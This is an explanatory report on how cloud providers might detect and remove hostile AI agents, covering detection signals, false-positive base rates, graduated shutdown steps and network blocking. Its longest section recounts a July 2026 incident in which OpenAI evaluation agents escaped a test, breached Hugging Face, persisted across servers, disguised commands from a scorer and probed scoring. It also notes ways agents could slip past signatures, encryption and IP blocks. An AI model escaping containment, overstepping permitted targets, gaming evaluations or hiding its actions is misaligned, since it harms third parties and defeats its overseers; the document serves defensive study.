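Some attacks change a chip's physical behavior, such as its power draw, because they misuse the hardware. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared several programs on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, including RowHammer, an attack that accesses memory repeatedly to corrupt the data stored next to it. RowHammer kept the GPU as busy as training did but drew only 237 watts, against 349 for training. Each program had the GPU to itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference would be detectable on a GPU shared by several customers. An agent that logs in to other people's accounts doesn't use the hardware in such an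 unusual way.

### Network traffic

The provider can see which addresses a workload contacts, when, and how much data passes in each direction. It usually meters this traffic anyway, and network operators further along the route see part of it too.

Hijacked cryptocurrency mining is the best-studied hostile workload that providers look for in this way. *CryptoCatch* (2026) describes a detector that examines the timing and size of network traffic. It scores 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of miners caught. After flagging traffic, the detector contacts the suspicious destination and checks whether the reply follows a mining protocol. *CryptoCatch* reports that this second step cuts false positives from an industry average of about 30% to below 5%.

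*CryptoGuard* (2025) detects cryptocurrency mining from inside Linux cloud hosts by watching the requests that programs make to the operating system. The monitoring uses about 0.35% of the processor. Detection takes around 85 seconds, which is soon enough because mining is profitable only if it runs for a long time.

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to detect than a hostile AI. Miners repeat one calculation and report to a coordinating server in one of a few known protocols, so a detector can look for a fixed pattern and confirm what it finds. An agent breaking into accounts may use the same websites, tools and encrypted connections as thousands of agents that book deliveries. If it queries a model hosted elsewhere, that doesn't distinguish it either, because the delivery agents do the same. It can also do a good deal of harm in 85 seconds.

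A change in a customer's usual traffic may stand out. The freight company's machines used to contact forty suppliers, and tonight they are contacting several thousand firms. The engineer can see this change, but only the firms being contacted can tell her whether the logins are failing. If the AI is spread over several clouds, each provider sees only part of the pattern. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that data volumes and internet addresses might expose a training run split between providers, but that this would probably be difficult unless the providers share what they know.

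### Content, and what encryption hides

The developer of a model that customers reach over the internet is the best-placed observer, because it can read the requests and the answers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored using its coding agent against about thirty organisations. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up to the IAPS report, note that AI agents carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, and they attribute its discovery to Anthropic's view of the whole campaign. According to IAPS, detection took roughly ten days, after which Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the targets. This is direct evidence that content can reveal a hostile operation and that a very narrow strike can follow, though detection may take ten days.

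Attackers can deprive a developer of that view. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that those who attacked the Mexican government used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company held the full record. A request that looks like routine programming to one developer may be part of an intrusion whose other steps used another developer's model. If the AI is a downloaded model running on rented machines, no developer sees any of its activity. Only the cloud provider could then inspect the workload, and it has promised its customers that it won't.

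Encryption enforces part of that promise. It can protect files on a disk and data crossing a network, but ordinary programs have to decrypt data in memory to use it, and someone who controls the host could in principle read it there. Confidential computing closes this gap by encrypting a workload's memory or otherwise sealing it off, even from the company that owns the machine. Hospitals have good reason to want this, because it would also protect their records from an AI that had broken into the host. But it protects a hostile customer's code, data and model weights from the engineer just as well.

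The provider still knows what hardware the customer has rented, how much electricity the building uses and where the network traffic goes. It can still switch the workload off, because stopping a virtual machine doesn't require reading it. But it can no longer inspect the workload to settle doubts before acting, and a provider in doubt may shut down too much or wait too long.

Heim and colleagues suggest that the same protected hardware could also let a customer prove something specific about a workload, such as which model it runs, without revealing the rest. This would help honest customers clear themselves of suspicion. The method needs further development, and proving that a program is a particular model is much easier than proving that nobody is misusing it.

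### Looking for sequences of actions

The IAPS report considers hostile AI agents that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months, with the skill of a sophisticated criminal group and without continuous human direction. No agent that capable had been seen in the wild when the report was written. The report calls finding reliable signatures for such agents an open research problem. A signature is a known trace, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of an attacker's server, and an agent that varies its tools may never leave the same one twice. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite malware, documented by Google, that uses a language model to rewrite its entire code every hour. They expect agents' signatures to be harder to establish than those of ordinary attacks, and to go out of date sooner.

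IAPS suggests looking at sequences of actions instead. Suppose the freight company's agent tries to enter a supplier's account and fails, switches to a different tool, gets in, and opens one harmless page to confirm that it has access. Each of these events happens constantly on the internet, but the order in which an agent combines tools, changes course after a failure and checks its success may be more distinctive than any single event.

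To find out, researchers could let experimental agents attack test networks and record what they do, or work out what traces an agent must leave to obtain computing power and tools. They could also set up honeypots, which are decoy systems built only to attract intruders. In one experiment IAPS cites, attackers based on language models directed about 90% of their commands at decoys. Decoys have an advantage over telemetry because an ordinary booking system would not normally connect to one. IAPS presents these methods as a starting point and says dependable signatures may not exist.

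Even a distinctive sequence is useful only to someone who sees enough of it. In the freight company's case, the model's developer has the agent's requests, the cloud provider has the connections, the freight company has its tools' logs, and the supplier has the failed logins. IAPS notes that the usual way of sharing intelligence about attacks relies on at least one party being able to piece together a fairly coherent account and pass it on. An agent that works across providers, accounts and countries may leave nobody with enough information to do that. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose an exchange where model developers, cloud companies and others would pool their signals.

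### Agents that are paid to break in

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and AI agents increasingly do this work. IAPS cites a 2024 comparison by XBOW, a company that sells such an agent, in which the agent matched an experienced human tester on about 100 challenges and took 28 minutes, while the tester took 40 hours. If testing becomes that fast, cloud providers will host many more workloads that scan networks, try passwords, exploit flaws and check whether they got in.

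Penetration testing by an AI agent is the benign workload hardest to tell from a hostile AI. The customer is paying for the same sequence of actions that would reveal an attacker, and the tester's agent will also trigger decoys. Their prompts are no easier to tell apart, because both kinds of agent query a model for ways to exploit the same flaw. IAPS acknowledges that an AI testing system might resemble the agents it warns about and have extensive access to a client's network. Recognising the tool doesn't show that its use is legitimate, because criminals have long used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for penetration testing.

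An authorized test differs from a real attack in permission, which the hardware does not record. The engineer needs to know who ordered the test, which systems it covers and when it ends. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving agents cryptographically verifiable identifiers, starting with agents that deal with critical infrastructure. An identifier could link an agent to a tester whom the engineer can call, but it would help less if a hostile AI took over the tester's agent along with its identifier.

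Permission to attack one system does not extend to others. OpenAI's evaluation agents became intruders when they moved on to Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be attacked. A provider could notice such a move if it had a list of the permitted targets. Testers may be reluctant to supply one, because clients often hire them to find out whether anyone notices the attack.

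## How often a strike would hit the wrong workload

Hostile workloads are presumably rare, so most of the workloads that even a good detector flags will belong to innocent customers. How often it flags the wrong workload depends on the base rate (the share of all workloads that are hostile) and the false positive rate (the share of benign workloads that the detector flags).

Suppose a provider runs one million workloads, 100 of which are hostile. Its detector flags 99% of the hostile workloads and 0.1% of the others, so it flags 99 hostile workloads and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the provider strikes every flagged workload, only about 9% of the workloads it hits are hostile.

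Catching all 100 would barely change that share, because the mistakes come from the huge number of benign workloads. For 99% of the strikes to be correct, the detector could wrongly mark only one benign workload alongside the 99 hostile ones. That requires a false positive rate of about one in a million, a thousand times lower. (The figure of 100 is invented. Nobody seems to have published a real base rate for hostile AI on a public cloud.)

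Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem for ordinary break-ins. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even a detector that missed nothing could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real, and he thought the person on duty would soon ignore them all. He also doubted that any detector could keep false alarms to one in 100,000 and still catch half of the break-ins.

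### Error rates of real detectors

There seem to be no published false positive rates for detectors of hostile AI workloads or for cloud companies' fraud detectors. The closest figures are for detectors of cryptocurrency mining, and they probably understate the false positive rate for hostile AI because miners are easier to recognise.

*Cryptomining Traffic Detection via Statistical Filtering and Deep Learning* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.10%, the same as in the example, though it was measured partly on simulated traffic. *CryptoCatch* had a false positive rate of 3.85% in one configuration, before its follow-up check removed the false alarms. Another configuration raised fewer false alarms but missed 20 of the 150 mining streams in the test.

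Detection would be harder in a cloud than in that test, where about one stream in 190 was mining, more than 50 times the base rate in the example. The 3.85% false-alarm rate is also per stream of traffic, and one workload can produce many streams. If the errors were independent, a benign workload with 20 streams would more likely than not trigger at least one false alarm.

The most accurate result comes from *MineHunter*, a detector that its developers ran for a month at the entrance to a large office building's campus network. It caught 99.7% of the mining, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. To match that 97.0% in the example, a detector could wrongly mark only about three workloads in a million. Very high accuracy may therefore be possible for a narrow behaviour. But MineHunter works by comparing traffic with the times at which a cryptocurrency creates new blocks, and a hostile agent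 has no such timetable. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival system, also describes MineHunter's method as neither accurate nor robust enough.

### How sure the engineer has to be

A strike can be worth making even if it will probably hit the wrong workload. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when the diagnosis isn't very likely, because the disease can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

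Let p be the probability that a marked workload is hostile, B the harm that a correct strike averts, and C the harm that a mistaken strike does. The strike averts B with probability p and does harm C with probability 1 − p, so its average value is pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when p(B + C) is greater than C, so the engineer should strike when

p > C / (B + C).

*The threshold model revisited* credits the medical version of this rule to Pauker and Kassirer. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives it in the equivalent form 1 / (1 + benefit/harm).

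If B is a hundred times C, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The detector in the example is well above it, since 9% of the workloads it marks are hostile. Striking every marked workload would avert 9,900C of harm and cause about 1,000C, even though roughly ten in every eleven strikes would hit an innocent customer.

| False positive rate | Benign workloads marked | Share of marked workloads that are hostile | Strike only if B is more than |
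|---|---|---|---|
| 3.85% | About 38,500 | 0.26% | 390 times C |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% | 10 times C |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 50% | C |
| One in a million | About 1 | 99% | A hundredth of C |

B is easy to overestimate. A correct strike still harms the AI's co-tenants and the people who depend on its work, and that harm has to be subtracted from B. If the AI has copies elsewhere, stopping one workload may prevent very little harm.

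The rule also leads to absurd results when B is very large. If B is more than about 10,000 times C, the threshold falls below the base rate of one in 10,000, and under the rule the provider should shut down all million workloads without running the detector. Someone who thinks a hostile AI could kill millions of people might well choose a B that large. The rule fails here because it treats C as fixed, but shutting down a million workloads does far more than a million times the harm of shutting down one.

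### Why many mistakes cost more than their sum

Customers protect themselves against the loss of one machine by keeping a spare, which doesn't help if the provider shuts down the spare at the same time. Suppose a storage system keeps three copies of every file on randomly chosen machines. Shutting down 1% of the machines cuts off all three copies of about one file in a million. Shutting down 10% cuts off all three copies of about one in a thousand, so shutting down ten times as many machines makes a thousand times as many files unavailable.

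Power cuts can also cause data loss. *Copysets* (Cidon, Rumble and colleagues, 2013) found that storing copies of data on randomly chosen machines is "almost guaranteed to lose data" when an outage across a whole cluster disables many machines at once. For a cluster at Facebook, the paper estimated that a better choice of where to put the copies would reduce the chance of losing data from 22.8% to 0.78%, but each loss would destroy more data.

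Simultaneous strikes also leave too few people and spare machines to repair the damage quickly. A support team that can restore one customer in an hour can't restore a thousand in that time. In the example, the 1,000 mistaken strikes do 1,000C of harm only if each does as much harm as it would alone. If striking all at once makes each mistake ten times as harmful, the total is 10,000C, slightly more than the 9,900C that the 99 correct strikes avert. The provider might then do better to strike in small batches, starting with the workloads it is most confident are hostile.

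### Strikes that can be undone

A reversible strike lowers C because the provider can correct its mistake. If pausing a virtual machine does a tenth of the harm of deleting it and stops the AI just as well, the ratio of B to C rises from 100 to 1,000. The threshold then falls from about 1% to about 0.1%, so the engineer can act on much weaker suspicion.

A provider may be able to reverse its decision much faster than it can reverse the harm. On May 19, 2026, an automated action by Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses. Google restored access to the account within about ten minutes, according to *Incident Report*, Railway's account of the outage (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). But the virtual machines stayed off, and the disks and network each needed separate repairs. The outage lasted about eight hours and spread to workloads that Railway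 ran on its own machines and on Amazon's cloud, because the system that directed traffic to them was on Google's. Customers couldn't retrieve their backups, according to InfoQ (2026).

Google's suspension of Railway is direct evidence about the harm of mistaken suspensions, though Google was not looking for a hostile AI. According to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026), it was responding to a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining. TechRadar reports that Google had warned the affected users, but Railway says Google did not contact it before the suspension. Railway's customers run around 10 million services, so C can be vastly larger for one account than for another. A provider that uses an average C for everyone will be far too willing to strike a customer like Railway.

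Milder steps can also do real damage. In *How Cloudflare erroneously throttled a customer's web traffic*, Hartman and Fleury describe how Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for websites, mistakenly limited a customer's bandwidth without closing its account. The customer's website stopped working.

### Why a second opinion may not help

A provider that struck only when two detectors both marked a workload would hit few benign ones, provided the detectors' errors were independent. If each had the error rates in the example, both would wrongly mark the same benign workload one time in a million, which is about one workload in the whole cloud. Both would mark 98 of the 100 hostile workloads, so 99% of the strikes would be correct.

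Their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both still flag about 500 benign workloads and only 16% of the strikes are correct. Even if it repeats a tenth of them, the provider hits about as many benign workloads as hostile ones. Detectors trained on the same data or watching the same signals will tend to make the same mistakes. Detectors that watch different signals will also tend to err together when a benign workload behaves like an attacker, as an authorised penetration tester's agent does.

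Adding a person doesn't necessarily make the errors independent. In May 2019, a customer of the cloud provider DigitalOcean started ten virtual machines in quick succession and ran them at nearly full load. Software that looks for cryptocurrency miners locked the account and shut the machines down. The customer had been running on credit and so had no payment history, which made the account look more suspicious and excluded it from a safeguard for customers with a good payment record.

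An employee unlocked the account 12 hours after the customer complained but forgot to mark the heavy use as approved, so the software locked it again about three hours after the machines came back on. A different employee then reviewed the case and permanently denied access, partly because of a link to an older account. The company restored the account only after the customer complained on Twitter. It later said it would consider requiring two employees to review an appeal before a final refusal. That would catch some careless decisions, but the same account record could still mislead both employees. Tech Monitor reports that Google made a similar mistake in 2018, when it suspended a customer after its software flagged possible fraud and a person reviewed the case.

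A second check is much more useful when it draws on different evidence. MineShark first flags suspicious connections by the size and timing of their traffic. It then examines how those connections relate to one another and contacts some of the destinations to see whether they are mining servers. Xi and colleagues ran it on a live campus network for ten months, and the second stage removed more than 99.3% of the false alarms. In the example, that would reduce 1,000 mistakes to about seven, and if the check still flagged all 99 hostile workloads, 93% of the strikes would be correct. With a hostile AI, the provider would have no mining server to contact, but it could ask the firms receiving the logins whether they are failing, or ask the customer whether it ordered a test.

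### Waiting for proof

Getting such answers takes time, and a hostile AI could use that time to spread. If the 100 hostile workloads double every hour, 10,000 of the million workloads will be hostile in less than seven hours. The same detector would then mark 9,900 hostile workloads and 990 benign ones, so 91% of the strikes would be correct. That share is higher only because the provider let the AI grow a hundredfold. The provider would also have to strike ten times as many workloads at once, which would cause more harm. A provider that strikes early has far fewer hostile workloads to remove, but most of the detector's alarms are false at that stage.

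Waiting for a little more information can spare many innocent customers. Suppose that one phone call would settle whether a marked workload is hostile, and let D be the extra harm that a hostile AI does while the engineer makes the call. Calling first causes an average harm of pD, whereas striking first causes (1 − p)C. If p is 9%, she should call first if D is less than about 10C. With B at 100C, she should therefore call unless the delay would lose more than a tenth of what the strike could save. An hour's delay is probably acceptable if the AI is guessing passwords slowly, but not if it is about to copy itself to other clouds. The calculation assumes that somebody answers the phone. Freezing the virtual machines during the call makes D much smaller, but briefly interrupts service if the customer is innocent.

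*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best length of time to wait after an alarm when few users are attackers, and a simpler rule for systems where the ideal one is too hard to apply. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than several common policies, including those that act after a set number of alarms. The study dealt with hackers, though, and a hostile AI may do its damage faster.

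Engineers can often act against an attack without knowing who is behind it, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Governments may find this harder because they have to respond to whoever is responsible as well as to the machines.

### How officials chose a response

RAND, an American research organisation, tested this in its Robot Insurgency exercises, which it ran four times from spring 2025 and published that October. In each two-hour run, participants played senior officials advising the US president. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials. Eleven of these officials made up one group, and the other six were spread among the 39 people in the other three groups.

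In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, so a wrong guess could antagonise the country whose help they needed. The players voiced these opinions in discussion. RAND did not assign different culprits to different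 groups and compare their decisions, so the exercises can't show how strongly blaming a particular culprit affected a decision on its own.

The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive, preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Fear of further attacks raised B in the threshold. But the players also wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything, and doubted that the government could do so or even knew which systems to choose. In the second turn, their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

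The players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. One was strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, which does little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Another was isolating data centres that were only potentially compromised. That may make sense whether the attacker is China or an AI, but if a data centre isn't actually infected, every customer in it loses service needlessly.

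## Removing AI agents from shared services step by step

Once the engineer in the freight company case is sure enough to act, she has to choose how much to switch off. She can slow the agent down, freeze it, cut its connections, cancel its passwords, close the account or wipe the machines. These are ordinary measures against any intruder. She will probably need several, because each one alone leaves the agent something it can use. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they disturb other people.

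| Step | What it stops | What it leaves | Can she undo it? | Who else notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle: limit how fast the workload can act | Rapid guessing, scanning and copying | The agent, working slowly | Yes, at once | People who use the workload, if it slows down |
| Snapshot: copy the machine's disk and memory | Nothing | Everything | There is nothing to undo | Usually nobody |
| Pause: freeze the virtual machine | Every program on that machine | Copies elsewhere, and stolen passwords | Yes, usually in seconds | People who use the workload |
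| Cut outside connections | Contact with a remote model, tools and copies | Programs already on the machine | Yes, quickly | People who reach the workload over the network |
| Revoke credentials | New logins with those passwords, tokens or keys | Open sessions, and thefts nobody has noticed | No, she has to issue new ones | Everyone whose software uses the same credentials |
| Suspend the account | Everything the account runs | Footholds in other accounts | Yes, but its workloads may take hours to recover | Everyone who depends on the account |
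| Rebuild the machines from clean copies | Anything hidden on them | Stolen credentials, copies elsewhere, and perhaps the flaw that let the agent in | No | Everyone whose workloads ran there, unless she moves them first |

Throttling helps most against an agent that succeeds by making many attempts. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked it in July 2026, or about 160 an hour over four and a half days. At ten an hour, the same number of actions would have taken more than ten weeks. But that limit would have had to apply to all the agents combined. About 700 took part, so a limit of ten an hour for each agent would have allowed 7,000 actions an hour in total.

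The engineer should take the snapshot early, because rebuilding the machine destroys both the evidence and the customer's data. The snapshot also contains the agent, so restoring it unchanged brings the agent back. The logs in the snapshot may be false, too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents in the Hugging Face attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of the commands it ran. The agents did this because they wrongly believed that the scorer of their test would read the transcripts, but the disguised commands would also mislead an investigator.

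Pausing a machine or revoking a credential may not fully stop an agent. A pause stops everything running on that machine, but copies of the agent on other machines can keep using a stolen password. Revoking the password blocks any copy that tries to log in, but a copy that is already logged in may not need to do so again. Revocation can also stop legitimate software, such as the freight company's payroll program if it uses the same password as the agent.

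Cutting only the connections the agent uses would spare the workload's other users, but the agent may share those connections with everyone else. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents passed messages through public text- and file-sharing sites and through datasets on Hugging Face itself, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the victim's account by the IT company noze. Blocking all those sites would have cut off their ordinary users too.

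### How Hugging Face removed the agents

The July 2026 intrusion is probably the best-documented case of people removing AI agents from a service that others were using. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an evaluation called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. The agents left their test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Hugging Face thinks the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

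The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, and went from controlling one of these programs to having administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the part of this from the first foothold to full control of a server at 4 hours and 53 minutes. Stopping a few containers might have been enough during those hours, but afterwards Hugging Face could no longer trust the servers the containers ran on.

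Hugging Face's security software detected the intrusion but did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call team immediately. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that this delayed the response. Staff eventually shut down the dataset service through which the agents had entered and cut off the agents' access to the internal network. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on July 13, about two and a half days after the agents first got in.

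After the agents' access was cut, Hugging Face removed their footholds, rebuilt the compromised servers and revoked the credentials it knew they had taken. It then began replacing a wider set of passwords and keys as a precaution. By late July it had also replaced encryption keys and wiped and rebuilt part of its core infrastructure, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

The precaution was sensible because the agents had scrambled much of what they stole. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered once they worked out the scrambling. If Hugging Face had revoked only the credentials found in the first search, most of the stolen ones would still have worked.

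### Who lost service

Shutting down Hugging Face's dataset service must have affected the people who used it to view and search datasets, but there seems to be no public figure for how many were affected or for how long. In an undated thread on the company's forum, *Dataset Viewer API returning 503 Service Temporarily Unavailable for all datasets*, one user calls the viewer critical to their work and complains that it has been broken for more than a day. Nothing in the thread links that outage to the intrusion.

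The rest of the site seems to have suffered little damage. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. This is a small nuisance for each user, but Hugging Face has a great many users, and any program still using an old token stops working until somebody updates it.

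Stopping the agents could also have affected other companies' customers. The agents used a program that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack. Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), so nobody had a reason to shut down all of Modal. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the customer's program during what it called its "counter-intervention", according to an extract in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). It is unclear whether the customer lost service.

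The agents also stored files in one user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI arranged to preserve the public files and then remove them, and found no sign that the agents had affected the company's systems beyond that account. It also says the agents did not affect the availability of OpenAI's own products.

### OpenAI's two removals

Before the agents reached Hugging Face, OpenAI had removed them from one of its own services, an internal server from which research programs downloaded software packages. Agents in the ExploitGym evaluation had made themselves administrators of the server on June 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI would have lost little more than one test run by stopping it, so very little justification was needed to do so.

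Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use made the package service unavailable. On July 5, responders took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. The outage lasted a little over a day, but the agents caused it, and only those last five and a half hours could count as collateral harm from removing them. OpenAI's description of the outage does not give the number of research jobs it interrupted.

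OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came up, agents reached the internet again through other flaws in the same package service. The rebuild had cleared the old footholds from the server, but nobody had removed the models that kept looking for new ones. OpenAI notes that it had trained some of these agents while agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. If they learned the habit then, it was in their weights, and wiping servers would not have removed it.

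Another alert followed at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. The same day, agents from a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to make themselves administrators again.

In the first hours of July 20, responders stopped six containers that agents had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI did not yet know that it was dealing with the Hugging Face attackers. It found out later that day, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had them on its list (see also Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

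OpenAI's second removal was far broader than its first.

| Target | What OpenAI did on July 5–7 | What OpenAI did on July 19–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Package service | Took it offline and rebuilt it | Blocked access to it, then removed it from the research environment |
| Evaluations | Restarted cyber evaluations on July 7 | Blocked ExploitGym and did not automatically allow lower-risk cyber tests to restart |
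| Network | Blocked some kinds of request | At first denied all outgoing connections from workloads in the research environment |
| Machines | Rebuilt the package service | Wiped compromised machines and began rebuilding a cluster, a database and storage |
| Models | Used them again in evaluations | Shut down the whole family of research models and stopped work on models derived from the main one |

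The second removal also took much longer. By July 23, teams had reported that every workload using that family of models was off, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives. On July 29, it found and shut down one more saved version of the family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find the last copy, even though it owned the machines, the control plane and the weights and had no outside tenants to consider. Its own researchers did lose network access and models.

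### Why a failed removal leads to a broader one

A narrow removal works only if responders find everything the agent could use to return. Suppose an agent has created 22 administrator accounts, as agents did at OpenAI, and responders have a 95% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, responders find all 22 only about 32% of the time, and the agent may be able to recreate the others from a single missed account. Responders can avoid the search by cancelling every administrator account, but this also locks out the legitimate administrators.

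When the agent comes back, responders know they missed something but not what. They then have to suspect any machine the agent might have reached, even if they have found nothing on it. Users may therefore lose service twice, and the second interruption affects many who escaped the first.

It can be less harmful to start with the broad removal. Let N be the harm done by a narrow removal, W the harm done by a wide one, q the chance that the narrow one works, and D the harm that the AI does before the second attempt. If the wide removal always works, starting narrow costs N + (1 − q)(W + D) on average, and starting wide costs W. Starting narrow is better when

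N + (1 − q)D < qW.

With q at 32% and W at ten times N, this holds only if D is less than about three times N. At OpenAI, D included the entire intrusion into Hugging Face, which happened between the two removals. On July 5, the responders could not have known about the intrusion. But they had found that the agents had administrator-level control of the package service, which was a good reason to expect a high D. Keeping the cyber evaluations off for longer would also have inconvenienced few people outside the company.

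### How hard the agents resisted

The agents made themselves difficult to remove. At Hugging Face they set up privileged workloads on 11 servers and arranged for them to return if somebody deleted individual copies. A control plane routinely replaces failed copies of legitimate programs in the same way, so responders have to cancel the instruction to replace the copies as well as stop the copies themselves. The agents also registered devices on the company's private network 181 times, often under new names and addresses, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's account that when defenders blocked one route, the agents tried another.

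Much of this persistence may not have been a response to the defenders. The agents worked from short-lived test environments, so they had to rebuild their tools repeatedly even when nobody was trying to stop them. No published account describes them retaliating against responders or moving to a new set of hosts to escape a shutdown. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who says that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud was only a simulation. On July 19, agents inside OpenAI's systems read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool, but OpenAI's timeline does not record any attempt to use them to disable the tool.

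Hugging Face also didn't have to remove all of the agents. Many of the runs had ended early on July 12, before it cut the agents' access, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. If OpenAI's test had reached a time limit, part of the removal's apparent success was luck. The models also stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout, where Hugging Face couldn't reach them, and agents were still breaking into OpenAI's systems six days later. An AI that held its own weights on hijacked machines could have kept attacking from new addresses, and nobody could have stopped it by switching off an evaluation.

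Responders also did not know how far back the activity went. An independent researcher later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and were sending unusual files to the company's servers by May 13, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed the evidence found no sign of a breach at that time. But a removal that covered only the activity from July would have missed anything the agents left behind in May.

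## Blocking an AI through the network

Suppose the engineer freezes the freight company's three virtual machines, then finds that the agent has already copied itself to a small hosting company abroad that doesn't answer its email. She can't pause or delete those copies, but internet providers can refuse to carry traffic to and from them, which would cut them off from the accounts they are breaking into.

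A cloud provider's engineer can block the traffic of a single virtual machine inside that cloud. An outside internet provider can't tell virtual machines apart, so it has to block an address, a domain name or a route that thousands of other people may also depend on. There seems to be no public case of internet providers doing this to a hostile AI, so the evidence comes by analogy from blocks on malware, a messaging app and pirated football broadcasts.

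### Addresses, names and routes

Every machine on the internet communicates through an IP address, a number the network uses to deliver data. An internet provider blocks an address by discarding the data sent to or from it. Most blocks target the older kind of address. There are only about 4.3 billion of these, too few for every device to have its own.

The domain name system (DNS) translates names that people can remember into these addresses. A customer's computer usually queries a DNS server run by its internet provider, which stores each answer for a while to avoid repeating the lookup. To block a name, the provider returns a false answer or none. The customer can get around this by using a different DNS server, and software that already has the address doesn't need DNS to connect.

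The internet consists of many networks run separately by internet providers, cloud companies, universities and others. Each network uses the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver data to, and the neighbours mostly accept these announcements without checking them. If a network withdraws an announcement and no other network offers a route, the machines in that block become unreachable from the internet, though they keep running. Networks generally ignore announcements that cover fewer than 256 addresses, so withdrawing a route usually can't cut off an AI's address without also cutting off the addresses around it.

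### Why the target's address is also someone else's

Websites share addresses mainly because of content delivery networks, companies that answer visitors on a website's behalf. The visitor's browser connects to the company's address and then sends the name of the requested site, so one address can serve many sites. When an internet provider blocks the address, it discards the connection before the browser has sent the name. Cloudflare is one of the largest of these companies, and its head of public policy says in TechRadar's *Cloudflare wants to fix Spain’s blocking of illegal football streams* that some of its addresses serve millions of domains.

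Most addresses host far fewer websites. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined firewall lists of suspicious addresses and found that fewer than 10% of the addresses hosted more than 100 domains. It concluded that such lists do little collateral damage. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,918 addresses that Italy had blocked to stop pirated football. About 1% of them, 131 addresses, accounted for 508 of the 510 unrelated websites that the study confirmed as still affected.

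A randomly chosen address is probably safe to block, but a hostile AI could choose one that many other websites share. It could do this without breaking into anything, by putting a website behind a content delivery network, which anyone can do, often for free.

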